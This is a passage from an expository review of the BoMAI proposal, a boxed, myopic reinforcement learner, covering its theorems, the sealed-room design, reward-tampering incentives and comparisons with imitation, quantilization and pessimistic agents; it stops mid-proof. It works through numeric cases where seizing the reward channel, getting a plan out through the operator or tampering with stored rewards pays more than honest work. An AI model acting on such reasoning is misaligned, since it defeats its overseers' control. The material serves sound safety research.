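Suppose BoMAI finds two world-models equally probable and knows that the mentor will try something that earns a reward of 1 under one model and 0 under the other. The episode will show which of the two is right, so IG is 1 bit. If η is 0.5, BoMAI hands the episode to the mentor half the time. If one of the models had a probability of 0.99 instead, IG would be 0.08 bits, and BoMAI would hand over the episode 4% of the time.

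Information gain (IG) doesn't count disagreements between world-models about actions the mentor would never take. So a mentor who never tampers with the computer's memory can't help BoMAI learn whether its reward is the number the operator gives or the number stored in memory. For that, BoMAI has to rely on its prior, which penalises world-models for the memory they use.

### What BoMAI can achieve

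The theorems about BoMAI's ability all depend on the *prior-support assumption*. It requires the true environment, μ, to be among BoMAI's world-models and the mentor's true policy, πʰ, to be among the policies it considers, so that both start with a probability above 0. The designers don't know μ, so they have to include a vast number of candidates, perhaps every computable function. The priors must also have finite *entropy*, meaning that BoMAI's initial uncertainty is a finite number of bits.

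**Theorem 1 (limited exploration).** If pᵢ is the probability that BoMAI hands over episode i, then

E[p₀² + p₁² + p₂² + …] ≤ η × H / ( w(μ) × w(πʰ) ),

where H is the entropy of the prior. The right-hand side is finite, so pᵢ must approach 0.

The proof relies on BoMAI having only a finite amount to learn. In each episode, BoMAI expects to learn at least pᵢ × IG, the probability of exploring times the information gained from exploring. Because pᵢ is at most η × IG, this product is at least pᵢ²/η. BoMAI expects the products to add up to at most H, so it expects the squares pᵢ² to add up to at most η × H. BoMAI initially assigns the truth a probability of w(μ) × w(πʰ), and dividing η × H by that probability gives a bound that holds in the real environment.

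BoMAI may still call on the mentor forever. If pᵢ were 1/i from episode 1 onwards, the squares would add up to about 1.6, and BoMAI would never stop calling on the mentor, though it would do so only about 14 times in the first million episodes. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, the conference version of the work, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) say the theorem essentially means that the probability shrinks faster than 1/√i. That is right except for occasional spikes, which the bound allows if they are rare or small enough.

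**Theorem 2 (accurate prediction on the mentor's policy).** With probability 1, what ν̂ predicts for an episode under the mentor approaches the true probabilities.

Cohen and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose ν̂ and the truth kept differing by at least ε in the probability of some course of events. BoMAI would assign those events a positive probability, and seeing them would change its beliefs, so it would expect to learn from the mentor. The exploration probability would then keep returning to some value above 0, which contradicts Theorem 1. The proof relies on the posterior probability of the truth staying above some positive number z, which happens with probability 1.

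An error of ε guarantees an expected information gain of at least ½ z³ ε (1 − √(1 − ε))². If z is 0.01 and ε is 0.1, this is about 10⁻¹⁰. The real gain may be much larger, but with a guarantee this small, a low exploration probability doesn't show that BoMAI's predictions are good. BoMAI can't calculate the figure, because it doesn't know which of its models is true.

**Theorem 3 (accurate prediction on BoMAI's own policy).** The same holds for episodes in which BoMAI follows its own plan.

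Hutter showed in 2009 that a predictor that relies on its most probable hypothesis converges on the truth if it gives the truth a prior probability above 0. This result applies to BoMAI's predictions of its actual behaviour, which is a mix of its own plans and the mentor's actions. Once exploration is rare, BoMAI's own plans make up more than half of that mix, so lasting errors about them would cause lasting errors about the mix, which Hutter's result rules out.

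**Theorem 4 (human-level intelligence).** In the limit, BoMAI's expected reward per episode is at least what the mentor would get in its place.

Suppose BoMAI's estimates of what its own plan and the mentor's policy would earn are each wrong by at most 0.1. BoMAI chose its plan because no other policy had a higher estimate, so the plan can earn at most 0.2 less than the mentor's policy. By Theorems 2 and 3, the errors shrink to zero, and so does the possible shortfall. Theorem 3 alone wouldn't be enough, because BoMAI could then underrate the mentor's policy forever and never try it.

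Cohen and colleagues speak of human-level intelligence because Theorem 4 holds for any task that the operator rewards. The human is the mentor, so a mentor who is bad at the task sets a low standard. They expect BoMAI to do far better, because it would learn everything its observations could teach it, which they suspect no human comes close to doing. If the operator supplied enough data about cancer, BoMAI might propose groundbreaking research even though the mentor knew little about the subject. They call this speculation. Once BoMAI performs well enough, its owners could dismiss the mentor, losing only the guarantee that it will keep improving.

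### Why nobody can run it

The prior-support assumption also makes BoMAI impossible to run. A true world-model has to predict what the operator will type, which can depend on what has happened in the outside world since the last episode. BoMAI therefore has to simulate the entire world and an enormous number of alternatives.

A commenter on the forum post pointed out that, as far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer needs exponential time to simulate quantum physics. Cohen answered that this doesn't affect the theorems, which require the true model to be on BoMAI's list but don't limit how long the model takes to run.

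BoMAI cannot be run in practice, but Cohen and colleagues defend using it because, they argue, "future AI" is too vague a concept to prove things about. A precise algorithm can be analysed, and they hope its safety features will carry over to programs that can run. In their 2021 paper, they compare BoMAI with minimax, the rule of choosing the move whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax is impractical for a game like chess, but they think nobody could have conceived of the game-playing program AlphaZero without it. The analogy supports studying BoMAI, but they accept that a practical version would still need its own safety analysis.

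### Two variants

BoMAI is rewarded for satisfying the operator, so it has reason to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues describe two variants meant to give correct answers.

One adapts *AI debate*, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. The operator asks a yes-or-no question and two agents discuss it by text. One agent is rewarded if the operator decides on yes, and the other if the operator decides on no. Debate is meant to reduce the number of false arguments that convince the operator, because an intelligent opponent is looking for flaws in them. In ordinary debate, though, either agent could also win by gaining power and settling the question itself. Cohen and colleagues would put both agents in the sealed room with the operator and have both lose if the door opens before the debate ends.

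In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Dai objected that each debater would have to simulate the other, which is impossible. Cohen suggested that each could treat the world as responding to both its own action and its opponent's, and plan for the opponent's most damaging choice. Dai thought this should work but found it hard to predict what would happen when superintelligent programs play such a game with a human as the judge.

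The other variant replaces the reward with a test of what the operator has learned. At the end of the episode, the operator reads a description of a hypothetical event and enters a *credence* c, the probability they give to it. The score is log c if the event happens and log(1 − c) if it doesn't, and BoMAI tries to maximise the expected score. Suppose it predicts that the event is 80% likely. With natural logarithms, the expected score is −0.69 if the operator enters 0.5, −0.50 if they enter 0.8, and −0.93 if they enter 0.99. BoMAI therefore does best when the operator's credence matches its own, and misleading the operator about the event would lower the expected score.

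BoMAI learns to predict such events from a log of how earlier ones turned out. It models the log as something its actions can't influence, so it has no incentive to rig the results. This variant still needs the box. Cohen and colleagues write that without it, the agent would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

Cohen says in the forum discussion that he started from an idea of this kind and simplified it into the reward-based BoMAI. He also saw a flaw in the original idea. If the test question is unrelated to the operator's question, BoMAI might answer a question about curing cancer by telling the operator not to bother, because there are bigger gaps in their knowledge of economics. He thought that choosing test questions to suit the operator's question might help.

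### Could it compete with other systems?

Christiano also commented on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* and doubted that its approach could compete with other systems on usefulness per unit of computation. He asked why designers with a model of physics good enough to simulate a person wouldn't do that instead and give the person a long time to think, which he expected to be both safer and more useful. BoMAI finds its plan by comparing every possible sequence of actions, which he put at 2ᴸ evaluations of the world-model for an episode of length L, or about 10³⁰ for a length of 100. Christiano bet that 2ᴸ simulated humans would be at least as smart as BoMAI, since they could carry out the same search and would probably think of something better.

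Cohen replied that BoMAI wouldn't need perfect simulations to be useful. Early on, it would use rough models of people, as people themselves do, and he thought it would far surpass human performance even then. A practical version would also replace the exhaustive search with something like Monte Carlo tree search, which examines a sample of promising sequences. He argued that, at that level of description, BoMAI is an ordinary reinforcement learner with an unusual prior, so little would stop it from being competitive.

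Christiano had some sympathy for this, but he saw a problem with the comparison, because Cohen proves that BoMAI is safe in the limit, where it needs an impractical amount of computation, but claims that it is useful long before then. If BoMAI became safe only by becoming uncompetitive, the proof would tell people little about the safety of any version they could use. Cohen agreed with the principle but didn't think BoMAI's safety depended on using so much computation. He also accepted that each approximation would need checking, because a new search method might allow a subprogram with its own aims. His reply about computation therefore concerns a system that nobody has specified and that the theorems don't cover.

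Christiano's main worry was that someone who relied on BoMAI would soon fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers, because BoMAI supplies "answers that look good to a human". Cohen hoped that repeated use would narrow the gap between convincing answers and good ones. A cancer researcher could ask for a proposal, leave the room to test it, and come back a better judge of the next one. But the speed of laboratory work would then limit progress, even with faster computers.

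Another commenter expected that the owners would feel strong pressure to remove the restrictions and run the system continuously in the outside world. Cohen answered that owners wouldn't do this if they believed it would wipe out humanity, and that BoMAI doesn't add to any existing temptation to try a dangerous system. His answer depends on the owners believing the danger is real, and an owner who had only seen the agent behave well inside the room might not believe it.

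## Which premises does the box break, and which does it leave standing?

BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and by then it has received every reward it is designed to maximize. Cohen and colleagues conclude that changing the outside world in any particular way wouldn't help it get those rewards.

Neither the sealed room nor the episode limit makes the agent less capable or less interested in reward. In the conference version, Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI would keep doing its task even if it became omniscient and knew how to hijack its reward. They present BoMAI as an exception to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, Steve Omohundro's claim that an agent with a goal is likely to seek power because power helps it achieve almost any goal.

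### The eight premises in the sealed room

The BoMAI papers came out before the 2022 argument and don't go through its assumptions, so much of the matching in the table is inferred. Entries marked "Stated" are what Cohen or his co-authors say, and entries marked "Inferred" are what follows from the design.

| Premise | In BoMAI's setup | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Maximises expected reward | Stands | BoMAI follows the plan with the highest expected reward for the episode | Stated |
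| 2. Forms hypotheses at least as well as humans | Stands | Neither the walls nor the episode limit restricts what BoMAI can work out | Inferred |
| 3. Weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Stands, as far as the room and the episode limit go | Neither changes how an agent values information, though BoMAI's planning rule does | Inferred |
| 4. Has no strong prior bias against the proximal hypothesis | Stands for hypotheses about the room | The room creates no bias; a space penalty in BoMAI's prior targets only models in which reward depends on outside events that the episode's actions caused | Penalty stated, the rest inferred |
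| 5. Testing is cheap | Stands | A test inside the room may cost no more than a step's reward | Inferred; Cohen counts this premise as failing for myopic agents |
| 6. Some course of action gains control of the channel | Fails for any route through the outside world during the episode; may hold inside the room | Nothing gets out until the door opens, but the channel is in the room with the agent | Outside stated, inside inferred |
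| 7. Can beat weaker opponents who resist | Stands | The operator is the only opponent within reach | Inferred |
| 8. Counts enough later reward | Fails for everything after the episode | The sum of rewards stops at the episode's last step | Stated |

Premise 2 stands because myopia limits what the agent aims for but not what it knows. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen separates the length of time an agent cares about from the amount of past experience it learns from. After 1,000 episodes of ten steps each, BoMAI still plans only ten steps ahead, but with 10,000 steps of experience. The box doesn't keep it ignorant of the world either. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that there is an outside world even if it never observes one directly.

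BoMAI departs from premise 3, but for a reason unrelated to the box. It plans each episode using only its most probable world-model. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 to a model in which reward follows the operator's judgement and 0.4 to one in which reward follows whatever number reaches the computer. A planner that averaged over both models might assign value to testing which is right. BoMAI plans as if the first were certain, so it assigns no value to the test, and it leaves exploration to the mentor. This keeps BoMAI from running the test, but if an accident or the prior made the second model more probable, BoMAI would plan with that model from the next episode on.

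Cohen's assessment of premise 5 differs from the table's because he considers the agent's horizon when judging how much reward the agent gives up by testing. Suppose testing means giving up one step of honest work, worth 0.6 in reward, and control of the channel would raise the reward from 0.6 to 1 per step. By the earlier inequality, an agent that averages over its models and has a horizon of 10,000 steps should test if it gives the proximal hypothesis a probability above 0.015%. With a horizon of ten steps, the probability must be above 15%. The agent gives up 0.6 in both cases, so the horizon changes only the benefit of testing, which premise 8 covers.

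Premises 6 and 7 still apply inside the room. The room contains the whole reward channel, from the operator's eyes to the memory cell, and a single person guards it. Cohen and colleagues claim only that any power BoMAI sought would be "bounded in scope to within the box".

### What the causal diagram rules out

Cohen and colleagues draw the setup as a *causal graph*, in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first directly affects the second. The graph connects BoMAI's actions, observations and rewards with the state of the room and the state of the outside world. An action can lead to a reward in two ways:

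- action → room → reward in the same episode
- action → room → outside world, once the door has opened → room → reward in a later episode

The second path may be as complicated as the outside world. The operator might act on BoMAI's advice, change an industry, and come back a year later in a different mood. But that path leads only to rewards in later episodes, so an action cannot affect a reward in its own episode through the outside world.

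In terms that Cohen and colleagues borrow from Everitt, BoMAI therefore has no *actionable intervention incentive* on the state of the outside world. Roughly, an agent has such an incentive on some part of the world if changing that part would increase the reward it counts and its actions can make that change. The outside world does affect BoMAI's rewards. An operator who slept badly last night may give lower ones, so BoMAI would gain if the operator had slept well, but it can't change last night's sleep. It could perhaps help the operator sleep better tonight, but the benefit would come in a later episode, whose rewards today's plan doesn't count.

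BoMAI has no incentive to change the outside world, but it also has no incentive to leave it alone. Suppose it finds two answers that would each earn the highest possible total reward, and one of them would lead the operator to do something disastrous after leaving. BoMAI could give either answer, because its algorithm breaks ties arbitrarily. The diagram rules out disasters that BoMAI would cause to increase its reward, but not harmful side effects of advice that the operator liked.

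The diagram also depends on the seal, because a leak would add an arrow from the room to the outside world while the episode was still running. In the interview, Cohen suggests watching for signs that information might be about to escape and ending the episode early if there are any. The seal then only has to hold until the last reward that the agent counts is fixed. If an alarm worked like the door button, with a reward of 0 for the remaining steps, the agent would lose reward by setting it off.

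The arrows discussed so far represent causal effects in the real world. BoMAI plans with its world-model, which might contain an arrow that the world lacks, and Cohen and colleagues warn that a "nice" diagram doesn't guarantee nice behaviour.

### Why neither feature is enough alone

An example with invented numbers shows what each feature contributes. The agent earns 0.6 per step for honest work. It earns nothing while trying to take over the reward channel, and the attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. Afterward, it gets 1 per step if the takeover succeeded and 0 if it failed. The takeover needs 100 steps in the first row and two in the second. In the third row, the agent gives up one episode to get a plan out through the operator. In the last row, it gets the operator to open the door after step 4.

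| Arrangement | Honest work | Plan to gain control |
|---|---|---|
| No seal; all 10,000 steps count | 10,000 × 0.6 = 6,000 | 0.9 × 9,900 = 8,910 |
| No seal; only 10 steps count | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |
| Sealed in 10-step episodes; all 1,000 episodes count | 10,000 × 0.6 = 6,000 | 0.9 × 9,990 = 8,991 |
| Sealed in 10-step episodes; only the current one counts | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 |

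In the first row, the takeover yields more reward than working for any horizon above 300 steps. A designer who was sure that a takeover must take 100 steps could remove the incentive by making the agent count reward over fewer than 300 steps. If the designer is wrong about that, the incentive can remain even with a horizon of ten steps, because a takeover that needs three steps or fewer still yields more reward than working (second row).

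Even a three-step episode could last a long time, because a step is one exchange of text and has no fixed length. In an unsealed room, the operator could read the agent's proposal, spend a month carrying it out, and then return to type a reward. BoMAI's door rule prevents this by ending the episode before the operator can leave to act on a proposal.

The third row describes a patient agent in a sealed room. The agent can do nothing outside during the first episode, but it can give the operator a plan to carry out afterwards. The total is slightly higher than in the first row because the outside work happens between episodes and uses no counted steps. Cohen says in the interview that if the agent has goals for the time after the operator leaves, "then you don't have a box anymore", since most of the plan can happen later. With these numbers, the agent doesn't need to be very patient. If it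 counts three episodes, the two options are equal at 18 units each, and if it counts four, the sacrifice is worthwhile, by 27 to 24.

Older proposals to box an AI were less secure. In the classic thought experiment, the confined AI talks to someone outside, and Cohen finds it convincing that a sufficiently advanced system could use that conversation to gain power. Locking that person in as well prevents this only while the door is shut.

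In the last row, BoMAI gets 3.6 fewer units of reward if it opens the door, however likely the takeover is to succeed. Even if BoMAI were certain that leaving would give it control of the whole world a minute later, it would still get only 2.4. It could instead finish the episode and slip something into its answer that takes effect later, but if the operator likes the answer just as much, BoMAI gets 6 either way.

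*Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post, describes a test that separates the agents in the last two rows. An agent can press a button that gives it a reward of +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. A myopic agent presses because it counts only the +1, and BoMAI does so by construction. An agent that counts both episodes refrains because 0 is better than −9. The post's aim is for designers to be able to build agents that reliably press, even though pressing looks foolish. An agent that refrains gives up reward now for more reward later, as the patient agent does when it sacrifices its first episode.

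### What Cohen says about short horizons

Cohen is more cautious about myopia alone than about the combination. He told his interviewers that an hour's horizon seemed safe enough, apart from his worry about the broken clock, but that lengthening the horizon "makes me a bit nervous". He did not say how long it could safely be.

He is more willing to rely on the seal when the agent counts nothing beyond it. If the engineering is right, he thinks this combination would "probably" make premise 6 false, so that no available action would let the agent take over the world. He argues that people can check the seal because the routes out of the room are limited. The agent can only put text on a screen, and engineers can check whether the electrical signals that do so are detectable from outside. The operator can only move muscles. An unsealed agent with a short horizon is harder to check, because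 its designers would have to estimate how quickly some unknown plan could work.

The drawback of the box is that BoMAI can't improve the world directly. For an answer to be useful, the operator has to understand it, carry it out of the room and persuade other people to use it.

### Which premises would other remedies deny?

The abstract of Cohen and colleagues' 2022 paper lists myopia as one of five recent approaches they discuss, along with their biggest concerns about them. The other four are imitation learning, quantilization, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning. The premises assigned to these four here are again mostly inferred.

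An *imitation learner* predicts what a person would do and then does it, so premise 1 fails. It has no reason to gain control of a reward because it isn't trying to maximise one. Cohen argues that it is safe because no human has ever taken over the world, so a good imitator that did so would be making an obvious prediction error. He says he would ideally like everyone to ignore his other suggestions and use imitation learning, though he acknowledges that others in AI safety doubt it is safe. The drawback is that an imitator, unlike BoMAI, isn't designed to do better than the people it learns from.

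*Quantilization* keeps some of the maximising. A quantilizer imitates a person but picks at random from only, say, the best tenth of the things the person might do, ranked by expected reward. Picking from the best fraction q makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the imitation model. Suppose the model gives some takeover plan a probability of one in a million, only because the plan can't be ruled out. Picking from the best tenth raises this to at most one in 100,000. But Cohen points out that a quantilizer set to the best trillionth could choose such a plan as readily as anything a person would really do. Such a quantilizer is simply a maximiser, so premise 1 holds again.

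*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilization to states of the world whose observed reward may be wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 states, and the one with the highest observed reward is corrupt. An agent that picks at random from the top 100 lands in the corrupt state 1% of the time. Picking from the top ten raises the risk to 10%, and always picking the top state makes it certain. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that narrowing the selection seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. A quantilizer that builds a successor also has no special reason to make it a quantilizer.

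Cohen suggests a partial fix for the imitation model. It could assign probability only to actions it is confident a person would take, and request another demonstration with the remaining probability. He has worked on an imitation learner of roughly this kind.

*Risk aversion* replaces the expected reward in premise 1 with a worst case. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent considers many world-models that fit its past fairly well, values each plan by the model that predicts the least reward for it, and picks the plan with the highest value. Suppose honest work earns at least 0.6 under every model, while seizing the keyboard earns 1 if reward follows the keys and 0 if it follows the operator's satisfaction. An agent that maximises expected reward and is 90% sure that reward follows the keys values seizing the keyboard at 0.9. The pessimistic agent keeps working because it values seizing the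 keyboard at 0 and honest work at 0.6 or more.

The pessimist is also reluctant to run the test that would settle the matter, because some plausible model predicts that the test will go badly. So premise 3 fails as well, and this is probably the agent Cohen had in mind when he said he had designed one that violates that premise. The protection lasts only while the agent takes that model seriously, so an accident that refuted the model would remove the protection. Like BoMAI, the pessimist relies on a human mentor, but it calls on the mentor when every option looks bad to it, whereas BoMAI does so when it expects to learn.

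One advantage of pessimism is that engineers have already built something like it. Cohen describes RAMBO, a learner by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes, who arrived at the idea independently. One neural network chooses actions to raise the expected reward, while another models the environment to lower it, subject to the constraint that the model must fit past data. Cohen thinks a scaled-up version could plausibly be safe and superhuman.

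As Cohen's example of the recorded actions showed, most of the argument still applies to inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers a person's goal from their behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives an example in which an agent of a related kind reaches a corrupt state where all the evidence points to a very high reward. The example had to be much more contrived than the equivalent for an ordinary reward learner, so these agents may be less vulnerable.

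Everitt and his co-authors study designs that give up premise 1 in a different way. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe *current-RF optimization*, in which the agent judges plans by its present reward function (RF). This design removes the benefit of tampering by changing what the agent values, and it works without walls. In BoMAI, Cohen and colleagues leave the agent wanting the reward it receives, and use walls and a deadline to remove every path to reward through the outside world. Current-RF optimization would also apply to tampering with the reward function inside BoMAI's room, where the walls don't help.

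Designers could also deny premises 2, 6 and 7 together by keeping the agent weak. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies agents that maximise a *proxy reward*, an imperfect stand-in for what people want. It proves that, in its mathematical setting, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But if designers restrict the agent's capabilities enough, some proxy with only a modest amount of information does better than the current state of affairs. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. BoMAI's designers want to avoid having to find the right level of capability, so they restrict where the agent's actions can have effects and let it become as capable as it can. The same box therefore has to contain the agent however capable it gets.

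## Will the agent believe that the outside world cannot affect its reward?

BoMAI plans with its world-model, so the sealed room removes its reason to shape the outside world only if that model reflects the room's effect. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "properly unambitious" when outside interventions are in fact useless to it, whatever it believes. BoMAI must also believe they are useless, but it starts with a great many false world-models. By Theorem 3, its predictions about its own plans become accurate, which should eliminate most of the false models. But one kind of world-model could keep predicting accurately forever and still give BoMAI a reason to act on the outside world.

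### Changing a reward after the door opens

An episode's rewards are numbers stored in memory, so something could still alter them after the door opens, even though the causal graph argument assumes they are final by then. BoMAI might trick the operator into starting some process, after leaving the room, that eventually changes a stored reward.

Whether BoMAI would gain anything from that depends on which of the two world-models mentioned earlier it plans with. In the operator model, reward is the number the operator gives, while in the stored-value model it is the number in the computer's memory, including any later change to it.

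In the earlier ten-step example, honest work earned 0.6 per step, or 6 in total. Suppose BoMAI plans with the stored-value model, and tampering would set all ten rewards to 1 with probability q, while a failed attempt would earn nothing. Tampering then has an expected total reward of 10q, which is more than honest work earns when q exceeds 0.6.

BoMAI may lose less than that if the tampering fails. It could work honestly for all ten steps and slip the plan's first move into an answer that the operator likes. If the tampering then failed, BoMAI would still have its 6 units, so the plan's expected reward would be 10q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 4q, which is more than 6 for any q above 0. The door rule also deters BoMAI less, because the zeros for the remaining steps are stored numbers too, and successful tampering could change them. If the door opened after step 4 and a failed attempt left BoMAI with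 2.4 units, the plan would have a higher expected reward than honest work once q passed 0.47.

In all these cases BoMAI is still myopic. The tampering happens after the episode, but the rewards it changes belong to the episode, so BoMAI counts them.

### Why experience doesn't settle the matter

If nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit BoMAI's history equally well. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano asked why the design needed special treatment of memory. He argued that if BoMAI acts on the stored-value model, the two models must make different predictions about what follows, and the wrong one then loses probability. That can happen only a limited number of times, so after some late episode BoMAI would never act on the incentive again. Cohen replied that he had wanted a result that didn't depend on BoMAI behaving dangerously first. He described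 Christiano's approach as trial and error with unsafe policies, whereas he wanted BoMAI to predict the results of such policies correctly without ever trying them.

Christiano also assumed that nothing corrupted the memory. If an attempt to corrupt it succeeded, BoMAI would find the altered rewards the next time it read its history, and the operator model would lose probability, just as the distal hypothesis did when the sheet of paper was in front of the camera.

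The prior therefore has to favour the operator model from the start. AIXI's preference for short programs probably wouldn't do this, because both models may have to simulate the whole world, and a program that then reads a memory cell need not be longer than one that reads a key press. The first version of BoMAI, in 2019, relied on a different prior and on assumptions that Cohen later called obsolete. In February 2020 he announced a new prior that penalises memory use.

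### World-models with a small memory during episodes

In the new design, each world-model is a *Turing machine*, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes divided into cells. It has a finite number of internal states, and a table of rules determines what it does in each state when it reads a given symbol. BoMAI's machines have five tapes:

| Tape | What it is for | Restriction |
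|---|---|---|
| Action tape | Lists BoMAI's actions in order | The machine reads it in one direction, during episodes |
| Noise tape | Supplies random bits, so that the same actions can have different results | The machine reads it in one direction |
| Output tape | Receives the predicted observations and rewards | Frozen between episodes |
| Bounded work tape | Provides ℓ cells of working memory | Never longer than ℓ cells |
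| Unbounded work tape | Provides unlimited working memory | Frozen during episodes |

During an episode, the machine reads an action, computes, writes bits on the output tape that encode an observation and a reward, and moves on to the next action. The world-model's probability for a given reward is the probability that random noise bits would make the machine write it.

After the last action of the episode, the machine enters a separate phase in which it can use the unbounded tape but can't write any output. It can then compute what the operator did outside and how the world responded, however complicated that was, and record on the bounded tape whatever matters for the next episode, such as the operator's new opinion of BoMAI's advice. The bounded tape is enough for the episode itself because the room and its contents can be in only a limited number of states. The unbounded tape is necessary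 because the true environment has to be on BoMAI's list, and the room at the start of an episode may depend on the outside world in an arbitrarily complex way.

The operator model fits this arrangement easily, since it simulates the room during the episode and the outside world afterwards. Cohen and colleagues describe such a model as one in which the outside world is "frozen" during the episode, and an agent expects no benefit from intervening in a world it believes is frozen.

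The stored-value model needs a longer bounded tape than the operator model does. Its reward for step 3 may depend on something the operator does the following week, but the machine has to write that reward during the episode, because the output tape freezes afterwards. The machine therefore has to simulate that week first, using only the bounded tape as working memory.

### What each extra cell costs

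BoMAI's prior gives a world-model with ℓ cells of bounded tape a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where the space penalty β is between 0 and 1. A model that needs 20 more cells than an otherwise identical one has about a million times less weight when β is 1/2, and 10²⁰ times less when β is 1/10.

Evidence can overcome a handicap like this. If the larger model assigned twice as much probability to each episode's events as the smaller one did, it would catch up after 20 episodes with β at 1/2, and after 67 with β at 1/10. The stored-value model can't catch up this way, because it predicts no better than the operator model as long as the memory stays intact.

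The 2021 version closes a loophole. A Turing machine can also remember things through its internal states, and doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one cell of tape. A machine with 1,024 times as many states as another could store ten cells' worth of information about the outside world without paying for it. Cohen and colleagues therefore define the space that a model uses as

Space(ν) = ℓ + log₂ S,

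where S is its number of states, and make the prior weight proportional to

β^Space(ν) / (S² × N_S),

where N_S is the number of machines with S states. Dividing by N_S stops the larger machines from dominating merely because there are so many of them. Cohen and colleagues prove that this prior has finite entropy, which Theorem 1 requires.

### Which world-models are benign?

Roughly, a *benign* world-model is one in which an episode's reward doesn't depend on outside events caused by that episode's actions. Cohen and colleagues point out that this can't be an exact definition, because a world-model is a machine that writes symbols, and a real event outside the room can't cause those symbols. The machine may also contain nothing that a person would recognise as a room or an operator. They therefore look for whatever in the real world behaves the same way as the model's rewards, and trace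 its causes.

The definition has four parts:

- A *real-world feature* gives a number between 0 and 1 for states of the world. It may be undefined for some states.
- A feature is *properly timed* if it has a value at least once between any two consecutive actions, whatever actions BoMAI takes. The reward entered since the last action is an example.
- A world-model *models* a properly timed feature if the rewards it predicts have exactly the same probabilities as the feature's values would have in reality. This must hold at every timestep and for every possible sequence of actions.
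- A world-model is *benign* if it models a feature whose value in an episode is never the effect of outside events that the actions of that episode caused.

When a world-model models a feature, maximising reward according to the model is the same as maximising that feature in the real world. BoMAI would therefore have a reason to influence the feature's causes. Cohen and colleagues leave aside the metaphysical question of what a state of the world is. They also accept that making "properly timed" mathematically precise would be an enormous project, but they only need it to be possible in principle.

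Applied to some possible rewards, the definition gives these results:

| What the model takes the reward to be | Benign? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's opinion of the work | Yes | The operator forms it in the room |
| The number typed at the keyboard, whoever types it | Yes | The typing happens in the room |
| The number in the memory cell when the timestep ends | Yes | The cell is in the room and the door is still shut |
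| How well the operator slept the night before | Yes | It is an outside event, but this episode's actions didn't cause it |
| The number in the memory cell after the operator has gone out and acted on BoMAI's text | No | This episode's actions affect the cell through the outside world |

A benign model can be wrong, such as one in which reward is simply a measure of the operator's sleep, and BoMAI would soon discover the error. A non-benign model need not describe a clever plot, since Cohen and colleagues note that its rewards may follow some feature affected by outside events, or may correspond to nothing that a person would recognise.

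### Accuracy, and the assumption about space

BoMAI can reject a model only for predicting badly. Cohen and colleagues measure how well a model predicts by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the model's probability for an event and the true probability. They call a model *ε-accurate on policy* after episode i if this distance is at most ε for everything that may happen from that episode onwards, given BoMAI's history and actual policy.

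This standard is strict. Suppose a fair coin comes up heads with probability 0.5, and a model always predicts 0.51. The difference for any one toss is 0.01. But the model assigns probability 1 to 51% of all future tosses being heads, while the true share will be 50%, so the total variation distance is 1. An ε-accurate model therefore can't make even a small error forever. It can still be completely wrong about actions that BoMAI never takes, so the stored-value model can be ε-accurate.

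The convergence result behind Theorem 3 implies that BoMAI's most probable model eventually meets this standard. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) proves that result without assuming that events repeat or that mistakes are reversible, which matters for an agent whose environment includes the whole world.

There is no general limit on how long a learner can take to drop a simpler but wrong model. In one of Hutter's examples, the simpler model predicts an endless run of ones, but the true sequence is n ones followed by zeros. The learner keeps the simpler model for n steps, and n can be as large as we like.

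The learner may also never settle on the true model. Hutter describes a coin whose chance of heads keeps oscillating around the true coin's while getting closer to it. A learner that always uses the most probable model may switch between the two coins forever, though its predictions will still converge. Hutter therefore proves only that the predictions become right, not that the learner identifies the right model. That isn't enough for BoMAI, because two models with the same predictions may lead to different plans.

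Cohen and colleagues therefore add an assumption that ties accuracy to memory.

**Space Requirements Assumption.** If ε is small enough, then with probability 1, every non-benign world-model that is ε-accurate on policy after some episode uses more space than μ.

Here μ is a perfectly accurate world-model. An accurate model has to simulate the room anyway, so if it also has to simulate how the outside world responds before it can write the reward, it should need more memory.

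The assumption covers only accurate models. It couldn't plausibly extend to inaccurate ones, because a crude model in which reward depends only on tomorrow's weather might need very few cells. But such a model would predict the operator's behaviour badly, so BoMAI would abandon it.

### Lemma 1: BoMAI stops using models that need more space than the truth

The proof has two parts. The first, called Lemma 1 in 2020 and Lemma 4 in 2021, concerns every model that uses more space than μ, whether or not the model is benign. We can call these *large* models.

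**Lemma 1.** As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually stops using large models approaches 1.

1. Combine all the large models into a single model, ρ, which predicts the weighted average of their predictions. Its prior weight, w(ρ), is the sum of their weights. Whenever a large model is BoMAI's most probable model, ρ must be at least as probable as μ, because ρ includes that model's weight.
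2. Consider the ratio P_ρ(h) / P_μ(h), the probability that ρ gave to BoMAI's history divided by the probability that μ gave to it. It starts at 1. If μ is true, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and plays games that are never in his favour. The chance that it reaches c or more infinitely often is at most 1/c.
3. For ρ to be at least as probable as μ, the ratio must make up for the difference in their priors. It has to reach w(μ) / w(ρ).
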